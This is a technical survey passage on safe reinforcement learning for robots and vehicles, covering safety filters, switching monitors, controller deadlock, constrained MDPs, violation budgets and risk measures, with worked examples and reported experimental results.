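The controller may propose any action, but only the filter's output reaches the system. The filter blocks every unsafe action and leaves safe ones unchanged, so its possible outputs in each state are exactly the safe actions. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action, and both problems have the same Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, because putting two different candidates for *V* into the right-hand side shrinks the largest difference between them by a factor of at least 1/γ. So the best value with the filter equals the best value when unsafe actions are banned. The controller also gets the same return in operation as in training, because the same filter is used in both.

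This argument holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes for an unsafe one, because a controller that has learned what the filter does can propose the best safe action itself. But the argument fails if the filter blocks any safe actions, because training can then do no better than the best policy that uses the remaining actions. In the return system, a controller trained behind the recoverable-set monitor cannot earn anything, while one trained behind a perfect filter can earn 10.

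The theorem covers discounted arrival times but not the expected time without discounting. With a reward of 1 on arrival, the discounted total is γ^*T*, so the trained controller would favour a gamble on arriving quickly over a slow but certain arrival.

### Learned filters in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for comparing safe learning methods. In the goal task, a small wheeled robot had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the circle task, it had to drive quickly along a circle without crossing a wall. The robot's observations have 72 dimensions in the goal task and 40 in the circle task. Oh and colleagues say the largest safe set can be computed exactly only up to about six continuous dimensions, so they trained neural networks to approximate it and to act as the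 backup controller.

They built two filters from these networks. The *value-based* filter uses the network's estimate of whether the proposed action is safe. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup controller, and allows the action only if the simulated robot comes to a stop without a violation. A stopped robot stays safe because the walls and pillars do not move.

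Oh and colleagues compared controllers trained behind these filters with two methods that have no filter. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits the expected cost of violations instead of ruling them out. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the learning algorithm also used behind both filters, had no protection except that a violation ended the run. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

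The rollout-based filter prevented every violation in both tasks. The value-based filter allowed some, though fewer than either unfiltered method. In the goal task, the two filtered controllers reached nearly the same return, and CPO matched them only when it ran well beyond the step limit. In the circle task, the controller with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and ended with a clearly higher return than the other three. One likely reason is that fast driving near a wall causes many violations in training, and the filter prevents those wasted runs.

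These results fit the theorem but do not test it closely. Nobody knows the return of the best safe policy in either task, so the experiments cannot show how near the controllers came to it. Oh and colleagues chose the threshold of the value-based filter by trying several values and keeping the one with the best return and fewest violations. The step counts cover only the main controller, and training the backup controller took another 2 million steps. If the backup controller has to learn in the real world, its violations during that training count too.

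An estimate of the largest safe set lets violations through if it is too optimistic and blocks useful actions if it is too pessimistic. The value-based filter, which relies on such an estimate, had violations in both tasks and a lower return than the rollout filter in the circle task. A rollout avoids letting violations through without needing a perfect estimate, but it depends on an accurate simulator and on a state that is certainly safe, which here is standing still.

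### The cost of the ban and of an untrained controller

The theorem compares a filtered controller with the best safe policy, so it does not measure how much the ban on violations itself reduces performance. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned filter and a test that shows this reduction. A simulated mass must stay within 1 m of a central point, but the reward is highest 2 m away from it. The best safe controller, calculated exactly, had a return of −219. A controller trained behind a filter that ignored the limit on acceleration reached −187, with a violation in every run. Banning violations in this task therefore lowers the best possible return by at least 32 points, however good the filter is.

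A simulated humanoid robot had to walk at a given speed without entering protected areas. It stayed out of them in 80.4% of runs without a filter and in 99.95% with the filter of Zhang and colleagues, which reduced its return by only 3%. When the robot was also pushed at the start of each run, the filter raised the share of safe runs from 21.5% to 85.5%, but the return fell by about a third.

The theorem also does not apply to a main controller that has never trained with the filter, such as a human pilot or a program bought from a supplier. It may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects and replaces with its own choice. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a circle task like the one above. A controller trained with the filter had an average return of 19.2 over three seeds, compared with 9.0 for one trained without it. A new controller trained with the finished filter had a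 return of 18.5. Part of the drop to 9.0 may come from a worse filter, since the filter learns from the main controller's runs and the share of safe runs also fell, from 100% to 98.4%. Even so, an engineer who adds a filter to a finished controller should expect worse performance and retrain the controller if possible.

### When to hand control back

A monitor that switches between two controllers needs a rule for returning control to the main one. If it never returns control, one intervention leaves the system under the other, slower controller for the rest of the run. If it returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the main controller may steer the system back into danger, so the two could alternate rapidly.

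Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, use two nested sets. The outer one contains the states in which the backup controller can keep the system safe. The inner one, which they call "safer", contains states from which no action whatever could take the system out of the outer set within two monitoring periods. The monitor makes a decision once per period:

1. If the main controller is in charge and some sequence of actions could leave the outer set within two periods, the backup controller takes over. One period might pass before the next check, and the second gives the backup controller time to act.
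2. If the backup controller is in charge and the system is in the inner set, the main controller takes over again.
3. Otherwise nothing changes.

Desai and colleagues require the backup controller to bring the system into the inner set within a finite time and hold it there for at least one period. This guarantees that the main controller regains control, and the definition of the inner set guarantees that it then keeps control for at least one period. The proof of safety does not rely on this requirement.

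One period can be very short. A smaller inner set prevents rapid alternation but keeps the backup controller in charge for longer, and Desai and colleagues let the programmer choose its size. For a drone flying between obstacles, they made the inner set as large as their conditions allow, so the main controller regained control at the same boundary where it had lost it. For the drone's battery, they set the two switching points far apart. The backup controller lands the drone when the charge may be barely enough to land, and the main controller takes over again once the charge is above 85%.

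Under the main controller alone, the drone flew a circuit of four points in 10 seconds but sometimes collided with obstacles. It took 24 seconds under the backup controller and 14 seconds with the monitor. The monitor added 4 seconds to the fastest time, whereas using the backup controller throughout added 14.

In 104 hours of simulated flight, the main controller was in charge more than 96% of the time, and the backup controller took over 109 times to avert a possible failure. The drone still crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. Desai and colleagues found that the monitor had triggered the switch each time, but the operating system had not run the backup controller soon enough. The safety proof assumes that every component runs on schedule, which the computer in the simulation did not ensure. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes.

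*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) treats the two directions of switching differently. Switching to the backup controller is urgent, so the monitor decides it from a quick estimate of each controller's speed and risk of collision. Switching back can wait, so the monitor first simulates 500 possible continuations over the next three stretches of road. It also subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of switches so far, which it never applies to switches to the backup controller. The monitor never switches back at intersections, in roundabouts or during lane changes.

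Luo and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, with 30 runs on each of four tracks. They compared it with a monitor that never switches back and one that switches back based only on the quick estimate.

| Track | Median time, never switches back | Median time, quick estimate | Median time, planned return | Average returns per run, quick estimate | Average returns per run, planned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
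| 1 | 251 s | 129 s | 152 s | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | no run finished | 108 s | 111 s | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 565 s | 427 s | 362 s | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 146 s | 117 s | 106 s | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Both ways of switching back saved a lot of time on every track. Planning reduced the number of returns by about a third or more without a consistent loss of speed. It helped most when a camera failed permanently during the run. In that case, the monitor with the quick estimate failed to finish 33 of 120 runs, compared with 6 for the planning monitor. The study provides evidence about switching back but not about a ban on violations, because the monitor trades speed against risk and the backup controller was not proven safe. On track 2, that controller finished none of its 30 runs even when it drove alone.

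### Filters that stall short of the goal

A monitor can also keep the system safe and leave the main controller switched on, yet prevent the system from ever reaching its goal. This can happen with filters that pass on the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Many of these filters use a *control barrier function*, a margin that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. They limit how fast the margin may shrink, and the limit falls to zero at the boundary. At each moment, they find the closest permitted action by solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program.

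In a constructed example, a robot's goal lies 3 m behind a wall, which extends 2 m to either side of the straight line to the goal. The main controller always proposes moving directly towards the goal, at a speed proportional to the distance. If the robot reaches the wall 1 m to the right of the line, the proposed velocity is 3 m/s forwards and 1 m/s to the left. The filter removes the forward part, so the robot slides left along the wall. When it reaches the line, the proposed velocity points straight at the wall and the closest permitted velocity is zero, so the robot stops. If someone pushes it a little to one side, it slides back.

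This condition is usually called *deadlock*. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) defines it as a robot at rest with a filter output of zero while the main controller still commands motion. The robot in the example could reach its goal by driving 2 m sideways and around the wall, but it never will, so it has zero violations and an infinite time to goal.

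Adding a progress requirement to the filter does not necessarily prevent deadlock. Some designs add a *control Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from the goal that each action should reduce, to the quadratic program. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) shows that, even with only one round obstacle, such a program can still create resting points away from the goal that attract the system from nearby states. Obstacles with hollows make deadlock more likely, according to *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (2021).

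Robots can also block each other. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) proves that for robots with barrier-function filters, the set of deadlocked arrangements is never empty and lies on the boundary of the safe set, so the robots stop where further motion would cause a violation. Resting points so close to the unsafe set are hazardous, and *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) points out that they lead designers to use very wide safety margins.

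Researchers have found partial remedies. A modified program in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) removes all unwanted resting points inside the safe set but only some of those on its boundary, and it guarantees arrival only from states near the goal. The 2021 work on hollow obstacles gives a method that confines deadlock to a zero-volume set of starting states, so a randomly placed robot almost never gets stuck. But methods that reshape obstacles mathematically to do this can require a lot of computation. For groups of robots, the 2022 analysis includes a procedure that provably resolves deadlocks and brings the robots to their goals. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) activates such a procedure only when a risk measure indicates that it is needed. *A Unified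 Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) still describes guaranteeing both safety and progress as an open problem.

Deadlock does not contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues, because a controller trained behind a perfect filter would get no reward at the wall and so would learn to propose the sideways movement. The main controller in the example, however, is fixed and does not account for walls. If it cannot be retrained, something else has to plan a route around the wall.

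### States with no safe action

The theorem also assumes that every run starts in the largest safe set. A strong gust, a shove or an error in the model can put a real system outside it. The filter then has no safe action to substitute, and under the ban all policies are equally unacceptable, even though a crash at walking pace is better than one at full speed.

Zhang and colleagues therefore use two objectives. Where safety is possible, the system maximises its return without a violation. Where it is not, the system minimises *peak harm*, the greatest depth to which it enters the unsafe set. A neural network *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the lowest peak harm still achievable after action *a*, with values of zero or less meaning that a violation is avoidable. If the main controller proposes *a*₀, the filter looks for the action that minimises

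‖*a* − *a*₀‖² + λ max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) + δ),

where δ is a small safety margin and λ a large weight. If *a*₀ is safe by this margin, both terms are zero and the filter leaves it unchanged. If it is not but other actions are, the large weight drives the filter towards a nearby safe action. If no action is safe, the second term is positive everywhere, and the filter moves towards the action with the lowest predicted harm. It needs no separate emergency mode. Zhang and colleagues prove that the predicted harm of the chosen action exceeds the minimum by at most *d*²/λ, where *d* is the greatest distance between two possible actions. For a single control between −1 and 1, the excess is at most 4/λ.

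In the test with the simulated mass, a violation was unavoidable from 350 of the 4,096 starting states. The learned filter braked at once in these cases, and its average peak harm matched the exact optimum to four decimal places. The humanoid learned to fall away from the protected area when a push was too strong for it to keep its balance. On the pushes where every method failed, its average peak harm was 0.153, compared with 0.253 without a filter and 0.165 for the best alternative. The difference from the best alternative is weak evidence, because single runs varied by more than the average itself.

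Neither guarantee holds for the learned filter in practice. The bound on excess harm assumes that the filter finds the exact minimum, and it applies only to the harm the network predicts, a prediction that may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues state that their controller has no formal guarantee of safety. Their measure of harm also leaves out how hard the impact is.

### Why a guarantee of arrival can leave no best policy

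A system can satisfy a ban on violations without ever reaching the goal, so a designer may want to add a second absolute requirement, that the system eventually reaches it. Miller and colleagues show that this requirement can leave the problem without a best policy.

Their example has a start state, a goal state and a reward state. From the start, the backup controller leads to the goal and the main controller leads to the reward state. From either the goal or the reward state, both controllers lead back to the start. Each step in the reward state earns 1, and all other steps earn 0. No state is unsafe.

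If the main controller always acts, the system is in the reward state at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and earns

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²).

For γ = 0.9 this is about 4.74. No policy can earn more, because the system can be in the reward state at most every other step. Miller and colleagues' printed limit of 1/(1 − γ), which would be 10, is therefore too high, but their conclusion still holds.

The policy that earns 4.74 never visits the goal. To satisfy the requirement, the system must go once to the goal instead of the reward state. If it first makes *k* trips to the reward state, it reaches the goal at step 2*k* + 1 and loses only the reward for that step, γ^(2*k* + 1).

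| Trips before the goal | Step at which the system reaches the goal | Total reward with γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 3.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.01 |
| 5 | 11 | 4.42 |
| 10 | 21 | 4.63 |
| 20 | 41 | 4.72 |

One more trip always earns more, so each of these policies is worse than the next. No other policy can reach the limit of γ/(1 − γ²) either, because the system would have to be in the reward state at every odd step and would then never reach the goal.

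Choosing at random makes the rule simpler but has the same problem. Suppose the monitor picks the backup controller with probability 1% whenever the system is at the start. The system then reaches the goal with probability one and earns 99% of the limit, about 4.69, but it first arrives after 199 steps on average. If the monitor picked the backup controller with probability 0.1% instead, the system would earn more but first arrive after 1,999 steps on average.

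A ban on violations does not have this defect, because the monitor can test each action against it. A deadline removes the defect from the requirement to reach the goal. If the system must arrive by step 21, the best policy makes ten trips first and earns 4.63. Another solution is to include the time to the goal in the objective, so that each postponement is penalised.

### The routes under a total ban

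Each of the four routes has a positive probability of a violation, so a total ban excludes them all, including route 4, at 0.1%, and route 1, at 4%. The vehicle can then only wait, so it never reaches its goal. If all the risk on route 4 comes from distance errors above 4 m, a designer could allow that route by limiting the ban to violations under errors of up to 4 m. The vehicle could then take route 4, but its chance of a violation would still be 0.1%.

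## Allowing a limited amount of violation

A *violation budget* replaces the total ban, which left the vehicle parked, with an upper limit on violations that is above zero. The designer then picks the fastest policy that stays within the limit. This suits systems that cannot reach zero risk, or can reach it only by standing still. It also requires someone to be able to say how much risk is acceptable, for example by pointing to the accident rate of the system being replaced.

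### Constrained Markov decision processes

The usual model for a budget is the *constrained Markov decision process*, for which Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, cite Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Each step has a cost *c*(*s*, *a*) as well as a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and the problem is

maximise E_π[Σ *r*(*s*_t, *a*_t)] over all policies π for which E_π[Σ *c*(*s*_t, *a*_t)] ≤ *b*.

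The sums are over the steps of a run, and *b* is the budget. A model can have several costs, each with its own budget. Oh and colleagues point out that their ban on violations is the limiting case in which *b* is zero. Many solution methods replace the budget constraint with a penalty on violations, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, and adjust the weight until the policy stays within the budget.

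The choice of *c* determines what the budget limits. If *c* is 1 for each step in the unsafe set and 0 otherwise, the budget limits the expected number of steps spent there. To limit the probability of any violation during a run, the designer instead sets *c* to 1 for the first entry and 0 afterwards. The state must then include whether the system has already entered the unsafe set, because *c* may depend only on the current state and action.

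### Averages, probabilities and tails

A budget on expected harm doesn't distinguish frequent slight harm from rare severe harm. In this constructed example, three policies each meet a budget of 1 unit of expected harm per trip.

| Harm under each policy | Expected harm | Probability of any harm | Average harm in the worst 5% of trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit on every trip | 1 | 100% | 1 |
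| 10 units on one trip in 10 | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| 100 units on one trip in 100 | 1 | 1% | 20 |

A limit on the probability of harm favours the policy with the rare crash, because it counts a crash and a scratch as one violation each. The last column shows the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average harm over a chosen worst fraction of trips, here 5%. It favours the policy with constant scratches. For the policy with the rare crash, the worst 5% of trips are the 1% with 100 units of harm and another 4% with none, so the average is 20.

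The choice of fraction affects which policies a limit can distinguish. Over the worst 20% of trips, the policies in the last two rows both average 5 units, so any limit on that average would accept both or reject both. Over the worst 1%, they average 10 and 100 units. A designer who worries about an event that happens once in 10,000 trips would have to average over roughly the worst 0.01% of trips, and few test programmes include enough trips to estimate that average.

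Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, also object to expected-cost limits, because these limits average the danger in one state over the whole run. Oh and colleagues cite some methods that limit the expected cost at each step instead of the total. This prevents a policy from concentrating all its permitted cost in one dangerous moment, but the limit at each step still applies to an average over all possible runs, most of which may be harmless.

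If a violation either happens or does not, as on the four routes, the three limits are equivalent. The expected number of trips with a violation is then the probability *p* of a violation, and the CVaR at the 5% level is *p* divided by 5%, up to a maximum of 1. Limiting the probability to 0.8% is therefore the same as limiting this CVaR to 0.16. The choice among the three limits matters only when violations differ in severity or number.

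### Choosing a route at random

Suppose the budget for the four routes is a 0.8% probability of a violation per trip. Route 3, with a risk of 0.7%, is the fastest single route that qualifies, at 20 seconds. But it leaves part of the budget unused, and the vehicle can do better by choosing between route 2 and route 4 at random. If it takes route 2 with probability *q*, it uses the whole budget when

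*q* × 1% + (1 − *q*) × 0.1% = 0.8%,

which gives *q* = 7/9. The average time is 7/9 × 14 + 2/9 × 30, or 17.6 seconds.

The mixture does better because expected time and the probability of a violation are both averages, so mixing two routes can reach any point on the straight line between them. Route 3 lies on the slow side of the line from route 2 to route 4. Even at route 3's risk of 0.7%, a mixture of two thirds route 2 and one third route 4 takes only 19.3 seconds on average. Route 3 is therefore Pareto-optimal among single routes but not once mixtures are allowed. With a single limit, the best mixture never needs more than two routes.

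Otsubo shows that in larger problems, too, the best policy for reaching a goal under a limit on failures is a random choice among deterministic policies, which the robot makes once, before it starts. These policies are generally not stationary, so the robot may act differently in the same place depending on how long it has been running. This makes a budget for failures harder to implement and audit than a ban on them.

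Whether the mixture respects the budget depends on when the risk is measured. Before the draw, every trip has a risk of 0.8%. After it, seven trips in nine have a risk of 1%, and the monitor has this figure when it lets the vehicle set off. An operator with a large fleet can argue that the total matters, since the fleet will average 8 violations per 1,000 trips, as the budget allows, and nobody is singled out in advance. But a passenger hurt on route 2 can object that the operator knowingly exceeded its limit on that trip when route 3 was available.

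The operator's argument seems good enough if the budget covers scratches or wear, where only the total matters. If the limit is a promise to each passenger, it should also hold after the draw. The designer then has to use route 3, which adds 2.4 seconds per trip.

A mixture can also look good only because time is measured poorly. If the vehicle takes route 1 on one trip in five and stays parked on the other four, its risk is exactly 0.8%, and the trips that arrive take 10 seconds. This mixture has the lowest mean time among arriving trips of any way to meet the budget. If a trip that never arrives counts as 120 seconds, the average is 98 seconds, and the mixture loses its advantage.

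### Spending a budget over time

Suppose the road is empty on half of all trips and the vehicle drives without risk, while on the other half it meets traffic and must take one of the four routes. If the 0.8% limit applies to the whole trip as planned before departure, the designer can choose route 2 for traffic, because a 1% risk on half the trips is 0.5% overall. The designer must choose route 3 if the limit applies once the vehicle meets traffic, since the risk on route 2 is then the full 1%.

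The best plan at departure therefore breaks the limit partway through the trip. The plan is not *time-consistent*, meaning that a designer who reapplied the same rule later would change it. This does not happen in a Markov decision process with a total reward and no limit, because the rest of a best plan is still best from every state the system reaches. The limit makes what the vehicle may do in traffic depend on how safe the trip would have been on an empty road.

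A designer can keep the total risk of a trip within the limit by making the remaining risk budget part of the state and subtracting the risk of each decision as the vehicle takes it. The same rule then applies to earlier and later decisions. Reapplying the full limit at every decision could let the total exceed it, because the risks add up over the trip.

Such an account leaves open whether the system may save up unused budget. Over a service life of 7,300 trips, a budget of 0.8% per trip allows 58 violations on average. A vehicle that takes route 4 for its first 7,000 trips will have used about 7 of them. It could then take route 1 on its last 300 trips, adding 12 violations, and finish with about 19. But each passenger on those last trips would face a 4% risk of a violation, five times the specified 0.8%.

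Saving unused violation budget for later makes sense when the harm builds up in the same object or person, as with wear on a part or a worker's radiation dose. It is hard to defend when each violation endangers someone new, because caution on earlier trips doesn't protect later passengers. In that case, unused budget should expire at the end of each trip.

### Requiring a safe arrival

A vehicle that stays parked meets any violation budget but never reaches its goal. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by requiring a minimum probability of success, *p*, instead of setting a violation budget. A run succeeds if the system reaches the goal without first entering the unsafe set. The method looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost, such as energy use, among those that succeed with probability at least *p*. In states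 where no policy can achieve *p*, it aims for the highest probability of success.

Calculating that probability exactly is usually too hard, so the method uses a *certificate*, a function whose value at each state is at most the probability of success from that state. If the certificate is at least *p* at the starting state, the policy meets the requirement. A simple certificate is 1 in the goal set, 0 in the unsafe set and γ times the expected value at the next state everywhere else. This certificate is hard to learn by trial and error because the system gets no feedback until it reaches the goal.

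Pan and colleagues therefore use a different equation. With values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, it is

*V*(*s*) = max{ *h*(*s*), min{ *k*(*s*), γ E[*V*(*s*′)] } }.

Here *h* is 1 in the unsafe set and −1 elsewhere, while *k* is −1 in the goal set and positive elsewhere, so *V* is −1 at the goal and 1 in the unsafe set. In other states, *V* is the discounted average of the next states' values, capped at *k*(*s*). The designer can let *k* vary from state to state, so the system gets some feedback before it first reaches the goal. Pan and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one bounded solution for each policy and that, wherever *V* is negative, the probability of success is at least −*V*.

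This bound can be far below the true success rate. Suppose the next step leads to the goal with probability 90% and to the unsafe set with probability 10%. With γ = 0.999, *V* is 0.999 × (−0.9 + 0.1), so the certificate guarantees a success rate of only 79.9%, while the simple certificate would guarantee 89.9%. Discounting lowers the bound further on long runs. A policy that always reaches the goal safely after 500 steps has a certificate of 0.999^500, or 61%.

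To correct for the discounting, the training method divides −*V* by the average of γ^*T* over successful runs, where *T* is the arrival time. In the 500-step example, this gives the correct value of 100%. But Pan and colleagues state that the corrected figure is not a certified bound. Neural networks estimate both quantities from sampled runs, and if the estimated average is too low, the success rate will look too high. The method therefore uses the corrected estimate for training and relies on the certificate for the guarantee.

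During training, the method tries only to raise the success rate in states where the current estimate is below *p*. In the other states, it also lowers the cost, and if the two aims require conflicting changes to the policy, it removes the conflicting part of each change.

The table shows results from four simulated tasks with *p* set to 0.5. A robot moves to a target in PointGoal, and an aircraft flies to one in FixedWing. In the other two tasks, legged machines run to a target while random noise disturbs their actions. Sauté, which works with a fixed cost budget, had the lowest average cost of the five methods that Pan and colleagues compared with theirs.

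| Task | Success rate | Success rate with the simple certificate | Mean cost | Mean cost of Sauté |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal | 78.2% | 45.3% | 61.5 | 73.6 |
| FixedWing | 87.6% | 47.1% | 36.8 | 44.2 |
| Safety Hopper | 94.3% | 32.2% | 43.2 | 56.9 |
| Safety HalfCheetah | 79.9% | 43.9% | 42.7 | 51.4 |

The looser certificate led to much better policies than the simple one, presumably because it is easier to learn from. Pan and colleagues report that Sauté and CPPO, which limits the CVaR of the total cost, often kept costs low by staying somewhere safe and never finishing the task. Methods that limit the expected cost did much better. This is only weak evidence against tail limits on violations, because the cost in these tasks arises at every step, not just in rare accidents. Pan and colleagues also based the cost limit on their own method's average cost, which is a harsh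 limit to apply to the worst runs.

The success rates are well above the required 50%, so *p* worked more like a tuning setting than a precise limit in these experiments. In the hopper task, the machine barely moved when *p* was 0. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 produced a high success rate at moderate cost, while values from 0.8 upwards raised the cost sharply for little extra success. A violation budget of 0.8% would require a success rate of at least 99.2%, and all the results in the table are well below that.

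Pan and colleagues prove that training converges, with probability one, to a *locally optimal* policy, meaning that no small change would improve it. The proof covers models with finitely many states and assumes suitable learning rates. A vehicle that has learned a long detour may therefore keep taking it even if a different route is better. And the policy is locally optimal only for the problem with the corrected estimate, not for the original one.

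A single success probability also gives a crash and a stalled vehicle equal weight as failures. If a designer would accept a stall on 5% of trips but a crash on only 0.1%, the specification needs a separate limit for each.

### What a failure limit buys

Otsubo's experiment shows more clearly how much time a violation budget can save. A simulated robot crosses a walled square with two obstacles, moving at constant speed and adjusting its direction every tenth of a second. Each turn has a random error of up to 15 degrees. The robot can take a quick path to the left of one obstacle, where collisions are more likely, or a long detour to the right.

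One policy was the fastest of those with the lowest probability of failure. Another minimised the duration of successful runs while keeping the probability of failure below 5%. Each ran 100,000 times.

| Policy | Mean cost of successful runs | Collisions with obstacles | Collisions with the wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest probability of failure | 19.34 | 9 | 0 |
| At most 5% failures | 16.10 | 2,735 | 279 |

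The budget made successful runs 17% shorter and raised the number of collisions from 9 to 3,014. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the robot hits, but few people who would accept a 5% limit in the abstract would expect a gain this small. Such a table is worth calculating for several limits before choosing one.

The robot failed in only about 3% of runs, although the limit was 5%. This is partly because Otsubo replaces the probability of failure with a discounted measure that is easier to calculate and never lower than the true probability. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, a run that succeeds after 16 steps still counts as 1.6% of a failure. The approximation keeps the true failure rate within the limit, but it also makes the robot somewhat slower than the limit would have allowed.

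A limit on the number of failures does not control which failures occur. Otsubo also tested a policy that includes the penalties from failed runs in its objective. When the penalty for each step after a collision with the wall was 1, this policy hit the wall 250 times. When the penalty was 100, it stopped hitting the wall. A limit on the number of failures can therefore be combined with a penalty for their severity.

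### A separate emergency controller

Lin and colleagues avoid specifying a budget by assigning safety and performance to separate controllers. At each step, the emergency controller chooses one part of the action and the regular controller chooses the other. The emergency controller tries to keep the system in the safe set for as long as possible, assuming that the regular controller will make the worst choice. The regular controller then minimises the average cost per step.

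For a fixed pair of policies, the probability that the system is still safe after *n* steps is roughly proportional to Λ^*n*, where Λ is at most 1. If Λ is 0.999, about 37% of runs are still safe after 1,000 steps. The emergency controller maximises Λ. If in every safe state it has an action that prevents a violation whatever the regular controller does, Λ is 1, and the policy it eventually learns keeps the system safe for ever with probability 1.

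When Λ is below 1, the regular controller minimises the average cost only over runs that stay safe, which is the same flaw as measuring the time to goal only in runs that arrive. The emergency controller finds the lowest achievable rate of violation, but that rate may still be too high, so someone has to compare it with a limit before the system goes into use.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a grid with 22 safe cells and on a simplified driving task with 169 safe states. In both, the emergency controller could switch to a "shield" mode that blocks every move into danger. On the grid, shielding lowers the chance that the vehicle moves in its intended direction from 70% to 60%, so avoiding danger takes some extra time. Across 100 training runs per task, the final policies had a violation probability of exactly zero and were more likely to reach the goal than policies from two earlier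 methods.

The shield was perfect by design, so the experiments show that the method learns to use a reliable emergency action, but they don't show how it performs without one. The driving task also breaks one of the assumptions behind the convergence proof. The guarantee applies only to the policy that the method approaches in the limit, not to violations during training, when the controllers choose some actions at random.

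### Violations while the controller learns

A controller that learns in operation changes its policy after each run, or *episode*, so the specification must define how to add up violations across episodes. Suppose the limit is 0.8% per episode, and the controller alternates between a policy with a 1.5% risk of violation and one with a 0.1% risk. The average risk is 0.8%, so if the specification simply adds up the differences from the limit, the safe episodes cancel the unsafe ones and the total is zero.

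Zuo and colleagues count only the excesses. If *v*_t is the expected violation of the policy in episode *t* and *b* is the limit, the *strong violation* after *N* episodes is

Σ max(0, *v*_t − *b*), summed over *t* = 1, …, *N*.

In the example, every second episode adds 0.7 percentage points. After 1,000 episodes, the total equals 3.5 violations more than the limit allowed in those episodes. This measure suits learning systems because standard training methods tend to swing back and forth across the limit. Zuo and colleagues give the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe errors can cause permanent harm that later caution does not undo.

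The measure still allows averaging within an episode. If the vehicle chooses randomly between routes 2 and 4 at the start of each trip, with probabilities 7/9 and 2/9, its policy has an expected risk of 0.8% and adds nothing to the total. If it repeats a fixed schedule of seven trips on route 2 and two on route 4, each trip on route 2 adds 0.2 percentage points. On average, the vehicle takes route 2 on the same share of trips in both cases, so a designer who objects to one policy should probably object to the other.

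To keep the strong violation low, Zuo and colleagues make the controller aim for a stricter limit than the real one. In episode *t* it aims for *b* − ε_t, where the *safety margin* ε_t is large at first, while the controller knows little, and shrinks as it learns. After an initial period, their bounds have the form

lost reward in episode *t* ≤ *e*_t + (*H*/Ξ) ε_t,

violation in episode *t* ≤ max(0, *e*′_t − ε_t).

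The terms *e*_t and *e*′_t are learning errors that shrink over time, and *H* is the number of steps in an episode. Ξ measures how far below the limit at least one policy can stay. A larger margin increases the bound on lost reward and decreases the bound on violations. Once the margin is larger than the learning error, the violation is zero. The margin must therefore shrink no faster than the error, but if it shrinks too slowly, the controller loses reward for no benefit. A given margin also loses more reward when Ξ is small, which happens when the limit is close to the lowest achievable risk. If no violations are allowed, no policy can stay below the limit, so the method requires a budget above zero.

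Zuo and colleagues let the margin shrink roughly in proportion to *t*^(−1/6). The total lost reward over *N* episodes then grows no faster than about *N*^(5/6), while the total violation stays almost constant. Running a thousand times as many episodes therefore lowers the bound on the average loss per episode only by a factor of about three. Other methods have a better bound on lost reward, of about *N*^(1/2), but most of them let violations grow at the same rate, and their convergence results apply to an average of all the policies tried so far. Zuo and colleagues' guarantee covers the latest policy, which is the one an operator would use.

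An "almost constant" bound on violation can still be large. This one allows the greatest possible violation in every episode of the initial period, and the formula for the length of that period includes the ninth power of *H*. A system that cannot tolerate early violations would still need a backup controller during that time.

In experiments on small random problems with 20 states and five steps per episode, the method kept violations near zero, while two earlier methods swung back and forth and kept accumulating violations. The method lost slightly more reward than the better of the two when the limit was fixed. But Zuo and colleagues multiplied the safety margin by 0.00001 in these experiments because the theoretical value was too cautious. The results therefore support the idea of a shrinking margin but don't test the margin for which the guarantee holds.

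## Putting a price on violations

With a violation budget, the designer fixes the acceptable risk and the travel time follows from it. The designer can instead decide how much time one violation is worth and let the risk follow. The *violation price* *c* is the number of seconds charged for a violation, and the problem becomes

minimise E_π[*T*] + *c* × P_π(violation) over all policies π.

This objective is a *weighted sum*. With a weight of 1,000 s per violation, preventing one violation is worth delaying 1,000 trips by a second each. Different violations can have different weights, so a scratch can count for less than a crash. The method is popular because it combines two objectives into one, which ordinary planning and learning algorithms can handle.

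### The routes at different prices

The table shows the weighted sum, in seconds, for each of the four routes at five prices. Waiting never reaches the goal, so its time is an assumed 60 s.

| Price | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Route 4 | Wait | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 s | 14.0 | 15.0 | 20.7 | 30.1 | 60 | Route 1 |
| 1,000 s | 50.0 | 24.0 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 60 | Route 2 |
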